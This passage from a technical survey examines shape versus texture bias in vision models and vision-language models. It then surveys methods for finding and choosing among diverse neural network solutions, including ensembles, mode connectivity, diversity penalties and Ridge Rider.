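Suppose a network classifies 1,000 cue-conflict images and gives 300 shape answers, 500 texture answers and 200 answers that match neither cue. Its shape bias is 300/800, or 37.5%, because the calculation excludes the 200 other answers. A network with 30 shape answers, 50 texture answers and 920 others would also score 37.5%, although it recognised almost nothing. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model can even get a high score by naming the shape in a few images and giving answers that match neither cue on the rest.

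*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested a standard ResNet-50. Its answers matched the shape in 11.7% of images and the texture in 48.4%. About 40% matched neither cue, and discarding those images gives a shape bias of 19.5%.

The shape-bias score can also rise while a network gets worse. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gradually reduced the precision of the numbers stored in trained ResNets from 32 bits to 2. Shape bias on the cue-conflict images went up, but on cleaner images of shapes and textures, the same networks became less sensitive to both.

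People may have chosen the shape so often partly because many of the textures were hard to recognise. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues asked people to name the texture and ignore the shape. Hermann and colleagues calculate that these participants got the texture right only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

### Where the preference comes from

Shape does not seem especially hard for convolutional networks to learn. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on Navon figures, which are large letters made of many small copies of another letter. They trained some networks to classify the large letter (the shape) and others to classify the small one (the texture). Both architectures learned the shape task at least as accurately as the texture task, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn shape.

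They then changed one part of ImageNet training at a time. Standard training uses random crops, which may cover as little as 8% of a picture's area. Such a crop often cuts through an object's outline but leaves its texture intact. Switching to central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

Altering the colours of the training pictures and adding blur or noise also helped. In the table, each row adds one change to the row above, and all figures are percentages. The last column gives accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet objects.

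| ResNet-50 training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 15.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 17.2 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + stronger changes | 33.3 | 27.1 | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
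| + three times the training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

The share of shape answers more than tripled, so the higher score is not just an effect of fewer texture answers.

Changing the training objective had a smaller effect. Hermann and colleagues trained some networks to predict how far a picture had been rotated, then froze the convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on top. ResNet-50's shape bias was 32.3% with this objective and 21.9% with ordinary labels, mostly because the rotation-trained network was worse at recognising texture. It gave texture answers 29.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the network trained on ordinary labels, while the shares of shape answers were similar (14.2% and 13.5%). SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture, had a shape bias of 37.0%. A network trained on ordinary labels with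 the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more than the objective.

Architecture made little difference in the most direct comparison. Replacing every convolution in ResNet-50 with attention lowered the shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a shape bias of 20.3%.

Networks that classify images by texture still contain information about shape but make little use of it, as with the vehicles in the Dominoes images. Hermann and colleagues froze an ImageNet-trained AlexNet and trained a linear classifier on its internal activity to identify the shape in cue-conflict images. The classifier was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 65.6% for texture, although AlexNet's own classifications matched the shape in only 19.3% of the images. For ResNet-50, the classifier's accuracy was 66.2% for shape and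 80.9% for texture. Shape was harder to decode from the layers closest to the output.

### How much is left for gradient descent

Much of the preference for texture seems to come from the training data. ImageNet has many breeds of dog with similar outlines, and telling them apart requires texture. Random crops make shape even less reliable. A network trained under these conditions may use texture because it is the more predictive feature, which would not require any implicit bias.

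None of these comparisons holds the training loss equal, so they cannot isolate implicit bias. Training on Stylized-ImageNet shows that gradient descent will find a shape-based solution when texture is useless, but not which solution it would find if both fitted equally well. The Navon experiment doesn't show this either, because each network had to learn only one of the two features.

The best evidence about the optimiser comes from an appendix to the same study, in which Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 16 broad categories using SGD with momentum, varying the learning rate and weight decay. Higher learning rates gave more shape answers and a higher shape bias. Shape answers were most common at the highest rate that still trained reliably, and texture answers were most common at the lowest rate tested. They suggest that larger steps add more batch noise to training, which might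 act like noise added to the pictures. Larger steps also rule out sharper minima, which could have a similar effect, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

In another network, Inception-ResNet v2, texture answers also peaked very early in training and then declined. This pattern would be expected if texture is the stronger feature and gradient descent learns stronger features first, though one architecture is weak evidence.

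The step size appears to influence whether a network relies more on texture or shape. Its effect is probably smaller than that of the training images, since changing the images was enough to turn a network that mostly used texture into one that mostly used shape. This experiment doesn't show how much the result would change with a different optimiser, such as Adam or Muon.

### Removing one feature at a time

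The strongest challenge to the texture account comes from Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the cue-conflict test favours texture for networks and shape for people. Style transfer copies colours and bits of outline along with the texture, and fills the background as well as the object, so the texture category takes up more of the picture. People answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline.

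They instead suppress one feature in ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy remains. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its global shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. A bilateral filter smooths away fine texture but mostly preserves edges, and converting to greyscale removes colour. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs in 16 categories. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with their captions.

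| Observer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture but nearly three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. A modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy that remained without local shape, so the architecture alone does not fix this dependence. However, some of the recipe's augmentations resemble the shuffled pictures, which may have given that network an advantage.

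The pattern changed with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five medical and five satellite datasets. Removing colour greatly reduced performance on most of the medical datasets, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. The satellite networks relied more on texture than networks in the other two domains, which makes sense because categories such as farmland or housing have no characteristic outline.

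Satellite networks that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet relied somewhat more on shape, and less on texture and colour, than those that started from untrained weights. Both were trained on the same satellite images, so the difference came from the starting weights.

### Why the two tests disagree

Both results can be correct, because a classifier can prefer texture without needing it to do well. Suppose a classifier gives two points to the category that the texture suggests and one point to the category that the shape suggests, then picks the category with the most points. It picks the texture category on every cue-conflict image, so its shape bias is 0%. But if we remove either texture or shape from an ordinary photograph, the remaining cue still gives points only to the right category, so the classifier is right every time.

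The cue-conflict test measures *preference*, or which feature a network follows when two disagree, while suppression measures *reliance*, or how much the network depends on each feature when they agree. Comparing reliance on shape with reliance on texture is also difficult because one transformation may do more damage than the other. In checks by Burgert and colleagues, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left measures of edge structure at about 18% of their original value, while the bilateral filter left measures of texture at 52%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the texture suppression looks milder.

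Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture by a set of hand-designed features and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

1 − J(after suppression) / J(original)

For example, if J falls from 4 to 3, the index is 0.25. They then compared blurred and warped pictures with similar index values. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy on the blurred pictures, which suggests greater reliance on texture and reverses the earlier finding.

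This reply is useful but inconclusive. Jiang and colleagues used different transformations and a different scale, and their Gaussian blur softens outlines along with texture. In checks by Burgert and colleagues, the blur preserved 66% of the shape measure, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter. The networks may therefore have lost accuracy under blur partly because the blur removed shape information. An index built from hand-designed features may also miss information that a trained network uses.

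Kim and colleagues took a third approach, selecting ten ImageNet categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as brain coral, and making clean images of each cue. They based their measure on how highly a network ranks the right label among all its labels, with 1 for first place, ½ for second and so on. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this measure, close to the neutral value of 0.5, and 0.77 on the original cue-conflict images. The shape and texture scores depend on the choice of categories, so a value near 0.5 may partly reflect a well-balanced selection.

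Whether classifiers rely more on shape or texture therefore depends on the test. There is stronger evidence that older convolutional networks depend on small-scale detail much more than people do. When a picture 224 pixels wide is divided into a 6 × 6 grid for shuffling, each piece is about 37 pixels across. Shuffling pieces of this size destroys details that could be called local shape or coarse texture, depending partly on how the terms are defined.

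### Larger models and prompts

Newer vision models generally seem to depend less on small-scale detail. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, five vision transformers kept an average of 84% of their accuracy under one setting of the blur, compared with 68% for five convolutional networks. Under one setting of the warp, the averages were 84% and 72%. The transformers also differed in their training data and methods, so architecture may not explain the difference. In the suppression test by Burgert and colleagues, an ordinary vision transformer did about as well as the modern ResNet-50, and the CLIP version came closest to people.

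The choice of test still matters for large models. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in every OpenCLIP model they tested and in every version they tested of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. But the original cue-conflict images showed no clear preference across the OpenCLIP models.

A vision-language model passes an image encoder's output to a language model, so a user can ask questions about a picture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues measured a shape bias of 52.9% to 73.8% when such models chose from a list of categories. CLIP, the encoder inside many of them, scored about 60% by itself. The full models' shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below to 7.4 points above that of their own encoders. The preference therefore depends partly on the language model and how it uses the encoder's output.

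Prompts can change a model's preference for shape or texture to some extent. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify either the shape or the texture, and also had a language model search for more effective wordings. Depending on the prompt, the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49% to 72%, with little change in accuracy. Prompts generally pushed models towards texture more easily than towards shape. Instructions also had a limited effect on people, whose shape bias fell only from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape.

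*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), by Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, covers more recent models and seven other conflicts between cues. The one closest to shape against texture combines the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. People named the picture that supplied the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, while no model did so more than 61.0% of the time. With prompts optimised to favour the coarse picture, four models chose it in 57% to 68% of cases. With prompts optimised to favour the fine one, they chose that picture in 48% to 67%. Prompts worked far better for some other cues. They got all four models to name the object in a chosen half of the picture almost every time, and to follow text printed over a picture at least 98% of the time.

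To find out why, the researchers trained linear classifiers to read both cues from each layer of the models. The classifiers reached 96% to 99% accuracy at the best layer for position and printed text, but never exceeded 72% for coarse and fine structure. A prompt can help only if the language model receives the information in a form it can use. Putting five worked examples in the prompt almost never shifted a preference in the intended direction.

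The team then left all the model's weights unchanged and trained 32 additional input vectors for the image encoder. These raised the share of coarse answers to about 99% in both models tested, and the share of fine answers to 98.7% in one and 87.4% in the other. The existing weights could support either choice, even though ordinary prompts could not elicit this.

### Does a higher shape bias make a model more robust?

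Geirhos and colleagues found that the network trained on stylised images was more accurate on almost every type of distortion they tested, including noise and changes in contrast, but not blur. A network trained on both stylised and ordinary images, then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, also scored slightly higher on ImageNet than one trained only on ordinary images (76.7% against 76.1%). These gains don't prove that shape was responsible, because training on more varied images could improve robustness in other ways. Burgert and colleagues cite work by Mummadi and others suggesting that stylised training can help independently of shape bias.

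Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training, and found that shape bias did not reliably predict how well a network generalised across all the tests. Networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On altered pictures, the relationship between shape bias and accuracy often depended on whether a network had undergone adversarial training, which uses images modified to fool the network.

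Yet when Hermann and colleagues compared 16 architectures trained with the same settings, those with a higher shape bias tended to have higher ImageNet accuracy. The sign of the correlation depends on whether the architecture or the training method varies, so treating shape bias as a cause of accuracy is risky. On the cleaner images made by Kim and colleagues, accuracy tended to rise with a network's sensitivity to shape and also with its sensitivity to texture, so a model may do best by learning to use both.

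Shape bias and robustness can improve together. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports improvements in both for networks whose training imitates the development of human vision. These networks had a stronger shape bias than an adversarially trained network, and the preference for shape also appeared when training used no labels. Each comparison used a single trained network per method.

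Training a model to rely on shape makes sense only where shape is the more reliable feature. For satellite images of farmland, doing so could remove some of the most useful information. Burgert and colleagues also cite Lucieri and others, who warn that it may be counterproductive in medical imaging, where diagnosis can depend on shape, texture and colour together.

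## Finding several different solutions to the same problem

If training tends to find a solution that relies on a shortcut, one response is to collect several solutions and choose among them afterwards. This helps only if the solutions behave differently on new data, and it is easy to collect many that do not.

### What makes two solutions different

Comparing weights can be badly misleading because networks with different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a network has two hidden ReLU units. The first passes on x₁ when it is positive, the second does the same for x₂, and the output is the first unit's value minus the second's. Swapping the units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes every weight in the network. The output stays the same on every input because the network adds the same two terms in a different order. A layer with 64 hidden units has about 10⁸⁹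 such orderings.

A swap like this is a *symmetry*, a change to the weights that leaves every loss value the same. Transformers have many more. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) describes how one can reorder the attention heads, or rotate the coordinates in which layers pass information to each other, and adjust the neighbouring weights so that the output stays the same.

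Comparing outputs avoids this problem. A simple measure is the share of inputs on which two networks predict different labels. But some disagreement is just scattered error. With ten classes, two networks that are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes disagree on about 19% of inputs. The choice of inputs also matters, since a network that uses position and one that uses shape can agree on every ordinary test image.

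A third option is to compare the features that networks use. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow et al., 2022) calls two networks *mechanistically similar* if the same changes to the input leave their loss unaffected. If replacing the background raises one network's loss but not the other's, the two are not mechanistically similar. This definition is the closest to what matters for shortcuts, but someone has to decide which changes to test. Disagreement between two networks doesn't show that they use different features, as *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) points out. A classifier and its exact opposite use the same features but disagree on every input.

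### What random restarts provide

The simplest way to get several solutions is to train the same network repeatedly from different random weights. Averaging the predictions of these networks gives a *deep ensemble*, which is often more accurate than a single network and less overconfident on unfamiliar data.

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) examined why ensembles of separately trained networks work well. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the weights from separate runs were almost perpendicular. Two networks that compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order could also have almost perpendicular weights, so the predictions are better evidence that the runs found different solutions. Copies saved at different times in one run made similar predictions, while separate runs disagreed much more. They also tried to get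 variety from a single trained network, for instance by moving its weights in random directions or switching off random units. The predictions stayed close to the original network's, even when the weights moved a long way.

The difference was also large on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. The average divergence between the predicted probabilities was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.153 for copies from a single run and 0.034 for one way of sampling weights around a solution. The starting weights contributed more to the variety than the order of the training data, though both had an effect.

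The computation needed grows in proportion to the number of networks. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), five is a common choice, and adding more brings diminishing returns.

If every restart learns the same shortcut, averaging the models' predictions reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors the shortcut causes. *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games* (Lorraine, Vicol and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in games between learning agents, where even many restarts often find only a small part of the range of solutions.

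### Paths between minima

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, showed that separate solutions are mostly connected by paths of low loss, rather than lying at the bottoms of separate valleys. They trained two networks from different random weights and joined them by a path of two straight segments that met at a bend. At each step they picked a random point on the path and adjusted the bend to lower the loss there. After this, the training loss and test error were nearly constant along the path. On the direct line between two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, by contrast, test error rose to 90%, no better than guessing.

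The networks along a low-loss path between two solutions don't all compute the same function. On CIFAR-100, combining one endpoint with a network 40% of the way along the path gave as low a test error as combining the two endpoints.

High loss on the straight line between two solutions doesn't show that they are different either. In the example with two hidden units, the network halfway between the original and the swapped version has outgoing weights of zero, so it outputs 0 on every input. So the straight line between two copies of the same function crosses a *barrier*, a stretch where the loss is higher than at the ends.

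Entezari and others conjectured that, after a suitable reordering of hidden units, there would be no loss barrier on the straight line between two SGD solutions. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed algorithms to find the reordering and used them to remove the barrier between separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. They also gave a counterexample to the general claim. *BUMP* (2026) notes that the ResNet result needed layer normalisation and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual, though later work by Jordan and others relaxed the normalisation requirement.

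Reordering units is not enough to align transformers, because they have other symmetries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) accounted for these and found straight paths with little or no barrier between separately trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 models. Li and Shen went further by transforming both networks, using gradient descent to choose transformations that lower the loss along the path between them. This almost eliminated the barrier for language models with 160 million weights and left only small barriers for models with billions. Many solutions that look far apart are probably close to relabelled versions of each other, though their predictions still differ in some ways.

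### When a barrier indicates different features

Networks that share their early training usually have no barrier between them (*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, 2026). Juneja, Bansal and colleagues found an exception that is useful for detecting shortcuts (*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, 2022). They studied copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in data order and the last layer's starting weights.

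"The dog was scared by the cat" does not follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that did best on such pairs with the five that did worst. They found no loss barriers on straight lines between the weights of models in the same group, but they did find barriers between the groups, even when they measured the loss on ordinary sentence pairs. When they clustered models by the size of the barriers, a model's cluster predicted its reliance on word overlap much better than its sharpness did. Models trained to recognise paraphrases formed similar clusters. Models near the middle of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, so longer training would probably not have changed their strategy.

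Lubana and colleagues tested the connection more directly. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with a small box whose position indicated the label, and another on images without the box. The first network relied on the box and the second on the object. A curved path joined the two networks with little loss of accuracy, but a straight path did not, even after the hidden units were reordered. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that whenever a barrier remains on the straight path after accounting for symmetries, the two networks use different features, and they prove this for a simplified model with one hidden layer.

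Solutions that use different inputs do not always have a barrier between them. In the linear model with two weights, the solutions (5, 0) and (0, 2.5) use different inputs, yet every point on the straight line between them fits the training example perfectly. A barrier can also remain because the alignment method missed a better match. This happened with transformers, where better alignment recently removed barriers that earlier methods had left.

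Changing the optimiser can also produce different solutions. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, construct a small ReLU network for which AdamW and Muon reach separate zero-loss regions. No zero-loss path connects these regions, although one can connect two solutions from the same optimiser. In GPT-2 pretraining, however, they found low-loss paths between AdamW and Muon models, along which the singular values of the weight matrices changed gradually. Some models along these paths generalised better to out-of-distribution data. Changing the optimiser is therefore an easy way to get different solutions, but it does not guarantee that a new solution uses the desired feature.

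### Demanding a difference during training

A more deliberate approach is to add a term to the loss that penalises similarity between solutions. This explicit regularisation is meant to find solutions that training would otherwise miss because of its implicit bias.

Lubana and colleagues turned the barrier itself into such a term. Their method starts from a network that relies on a cue, such as the box, and fine-tunes it on images without the cue. Besides the usual classification loss, it includes

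|1 − L(random point on the line to the old weights)|

where L is the loss on images with the cue. This pushes the loss between the old and new weights towards 1 and so creates a barrier. A third term brings the network's average internal response to each class with the cue closer to its response without it.

They tested this on a network trained with the box in 60% of its images, using 2,500 clean images for fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 75.7% on images without a box but 23.6% when the box was in a random position. With the new method, the accuracies were 74.1% and 73.4%. When they kept the box but replaced the object with one from a random class, ordinary fine-tuning still gave the label matching the box 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the new method. The new method was less successful on CIFAR-100 when 90% of the original training images had the cue, giving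 the label matching the cue 46.0% of the time.

#### Different input gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train many classifiers at once and penalise pairs that respond to the same changes in the input. The *input gradient* ∇g(h) lists how much a classifier's top score changes with each number in its input h. The added term is

λ Σ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)

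summed over pairs of classifiers and training examples, where λ sets its strength. In the linear model with two weights, the input gradient is simply (w₁, w₂). Two copies of (1, 2) have a dot product of 5, while (5, 0) and (0, 2.5) have a product of 0, so the penalty favours the pair in which each model uses a different input. It does not stop at zero, though. The solutions (7, −1) and (−5, 5) have a product of −40, and in a linear model the penalty would keep pushing such pairs apart without limit.

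The main experiment used collages of four small pictures, one each from MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. All four pictures predicted the label in training, but only one did in each test. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best classifier in the collection on each test. Guessing gives 50%.

| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
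| 32 random restarts | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 classifiers with penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 32 classifiers with penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 classifiers with penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Only the tested picture predictive in training | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

The classifiers from all 32 restarts used only the MNIST digit, whereas the penalised collections included classifiers for all four pictures. These figures assume that the best classifier is chosen for each test, so they measure what the collection contains, not what a user would get. Teney and colleagues also warn that a classifier may mix reliable features with shortcuts if the collection is too small, and that a good solution may be split across several classifiers if it is too large. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, their own version of the method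 found only the digit.

#### Disagreement on unlabelled data

Two other methods compare predictions instead of gradients. They require unlabelled examples where the features do not occur together, such as cows on sand when every cow in the training data stands on grass.

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called *heads*. Each must fit the labelled data, and the loss adds a multiple of the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions on the unlabelled data,

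I = Σ p(a, b) ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where p(a, b) is the share of examples on which one head predicts a and the other b. Suppose each head assigns each of two labels to half the examples. If the heads always agree, I is ln 2, or about 0.69. If they always disagree, it is also 0.69, and it is zero only when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. The penalty therefore does not reward a head for simply reversing another's answers. An optional term keeps each head's mix of labels close to an expected mix, so that no head gives every unlabelled example the same label.

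DivDis was tested on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image of a water bird had a water background and every training image of a land bird had a land background. The unlabelled images included all four combinations of bird and background. DivDis used two heads and 16 labels to choose between them, and its accuracy on the worst group was 82.4%. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, and choosing the better of the two raised this only to 36.0% because neither network was good.

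DivDis does not always perform best. On the standard CelebA benchmark, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while another method, JTT, reached 81.1% when researchers tuned it with group labels. When they tuned both methods on average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, propose D-BAT, which trains the models one after another. The first trains normally. The second must also fit the training data, but its loss includes a multiple of

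A = −ln[p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)]

averaged over the unlabelled examples, where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' predicted probabilities for classes 0 and 1. If both give class 1 a probability of 0.9, A is 1.71. If the second model switches to 0.1, A falls to 0.20. Pagliardini and colleagues found that training both models at once was unstable.

The method was demonstrated on two classes of points in a plane that could be separated either by a vertical line or by a more complex boundary based on height. The first model learned the vertical line and the second the complex boundary. Averaging their predictions gave the two classes nearly equal probabilities wherever the models disagreed, a useful warning that the training data do not determine the answer there.

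Unlike mutual information, A is lowest when the second model reverses the first one's answers. If the unlabelled pictures all came from a different camera, the second model could detect the camera and reverse the first model's answers on those pictures, without learning anything new about the objects. The method therefore depends heavily on the choice of unlabelled data.

### Choosing among the solutions

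All these methods leave the user with several candidates, and the usual next step is to compare their errors on held-out examples. Picking the best result among many makes it look better than it is, because some of the winner's success may be luck. A standard bound limits this effect. For one fixed candidate and n independent held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). For k candidates, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most k times as large. Setting that equal to d and solving for ε gives

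ε = √[ln(2k/d) / (2n)]

With probability at least 1 − d, every candidate's true error is within ε of its measured error. For 20 candidates, 1,000 examples and d = 0.05, ε is 0.058. The candidate with the lowest measured error then has a true error at most 2ε, or about 12 percentage points, higher than that of the best candidate. With 1,000 candidates, ε would rise only to 0.073.

In DivDis, 16 labelled examples can be enough to identify the better of two heads, even though ε is 0.37 and the sample doesn't give a good estimate of that head's error. DivDis uses labels for the examples where the heads disagree most, and with two classes exactly one head is right on each disagreement. If the better head is right on 90% of these disagreements, the probability that a random sample of 16 fails to favour it is below 1 in 10,000.

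We don't train directly for good performance on the held-out examples because that would turn them into training examples, and a large network could memorise all 1,000 labels without improving on anything else. *Ridge Rider* (Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues, 2020), which searches for solutions along eigenvectors of the Hessian, explains this choice with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Choosing one of 20 finished candidates leaves far less room to overfit the held-out examples. The risk of overfitting grows if the user keeps generating new candidates in response to the held-out scores, because the bound assumes that the candidates do not depend on those examples.

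The bound also doesn't apply to conditions that the held-out examples don't cover. If every held-out water bird has water behind it, even a tiny ε is no reason to prefer a classifier that uses the bird over one that uses the background. Choosing between solutions requires some information from outside the training conditions, though sometimes very little. On images that pair a digit with a vehicle, Lee and colleagues found that one label for a conflicting pair was enough to choose the right head. They could also choose without new labels by checking which part of a training image each head used, but only because they already knew that the vehicle was the intended feature. For agents that must cooperate with strangers, the outside information can come from partners they didn't train with.

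## Ridge Rider: following the Hessian's eigenvectors

*Ridge Rider*, by Parker-Holder and colleagues, finds different solutions by changing the path that training takes. It starts at a saddle point and moves a separate copy of the weights along each direction of negative curvature. It normally leaves the loss unchanged, whereas the other methods that train for different solutions add a penalty to it.

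### Why gradient descent takes one way down

Near a saddle point or a minimum, each gradient descent step multiplies the distance from that point along an eigenvector with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. The distance grows where λ is negative, and fastest where λ is most negative. With η = 0.01 and curvatures of −4 and −1, the distances grow by factors of 1.04 and 1.01 per step, or about 51 and 2.7 over 100 steps. Starting many copies near the same saddle point therefore adds little variety, because nearly all of them turn towards the same direction.

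This is also why linear networks learn strong features first. For the two-layer network with features of strength 4 and 1, the negative eigenvalues of the Hessian at zero weights are −4 and −1.

The following loss has the same two curvatures at the origin:

L(x, y) = −2x² − ½y² + ½x⁴ + y⁴/64 + 3x²y²

The fourth powers eventually stop the loss from decreasing in each direction. The last term is large only when both x and y are far from zero, so it penalizes moving far in both directions at once.

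Suppose gradient descent starts at (0.01, 0.01) with very small steps. When x reaches 0.41, y is still only about 0.02, and from then on the last term pushes y back towards zero. Training ends at (1.41, 0), where L = −2. The minima at (0, 4) and (0, −4) are deeper, with L = −4. Starting from y = 0.01, gradient descent would reach one of them only if x started within about 4 × 10⁻⁸ of zero.

### The algorithm

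Ridge Rider treats the choice of direction as a search problem:

1. **Find a starting point.** The *maximally invariant saddle* has the smallest gradient among the points that every symmetry of the problem leaves unchanged. For a neural network, weights near zero serve as an approximation. For an agent whose policy is a table of probabilities, the algorithm looks for a small gradient and choices that are as random as possible.
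2. **Branch.** Compute the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, which Parker-Holder and colleagues call *ridges*, and put them on a list. Each ridge leads in two opposite directions.
3. **Ride.** Take a ridge from the list and move a small step along it. Compute the eigenvectors at the new point, and continue along the one that overlaps most with the previous direction.
4. **Stop.** End the ride when, for example, the curvature is no longer negative, the loss stops falling, or no eigenvector overlaps enough with the last one.
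5. **Branch again.** Add the ridges at the new point to the list. If there are none, gradient descent can finish the descent to a minimum.

The indices of the ridges chosen at successive branching points form a *fingerprint*. For example, [2, 1] means following the ridge with the second most negative eigenvalue at the start and the one with the most negative eigenvalue at the next branching point. An older method by Satoh and Nakano also moved along eigenvectors, but it tried them all at each step and kept the best, so it was still greedy and produced only one solution.

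In the two-variable example, the second ridge runs along y. At a point (0, y), the curvature is −4 + 6y² along x and −1 + 3y²/16 along y. The two are equal at y = 0.72, and beyond that point y is the direction of most negative curvature. A rule that always followed the eigenvector with the second most negative eigenvalue would switch to x there, whereas the overlap rule stays on y. The curvature along y reaches zero at y = 2.31, where the loss is −2.2, and gradient descent can then continue to (0, 4). Following both ridges in both directions finds all four minima.

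The last stage needs small steps because the sharpness is 92 at the deeper minimum, (0, 4), compared with 11 at (1.41, 0). Gradient descent can settle at the deeper minimum only if η is below 0.022.

The origin in this example is strictly a maximum rather than a saddle point, because the loss falls in every direction. A referee for Parker-Holder and colleagues' paper raised the same objection to its two-dimensional illustration. The method still works here, because a ride needs only a zero gradient and negative curvature. Some saddle points have no ridges, which is a more serious problem. With three weights in sequence and loss ½(uvw − 1)², every second derivative is zero at the origin, so the search would have to start somewhere else.

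Different ridges can lead to the same solutions. Without the 3x²y² term, the minima would be at (±1.41, ±4), and a search starting along either ridge could reach all four by branching again. The first choice matters only if following one direction prevents the search from later following another, much as learning a strong feature can leave too little gradient to learn a weaker one.

### Symmetries reduce the number of branches

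A network with a million weights could have hundreds of thousands of ridges, but symmetries make many of them equivalent. Suppose a network has n weights, including N interchangeable groups of m weights each. Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that at a point where swapping these groups changes nothing, the Hessian has at most n − m(N − 2) distinct eigenvalues.

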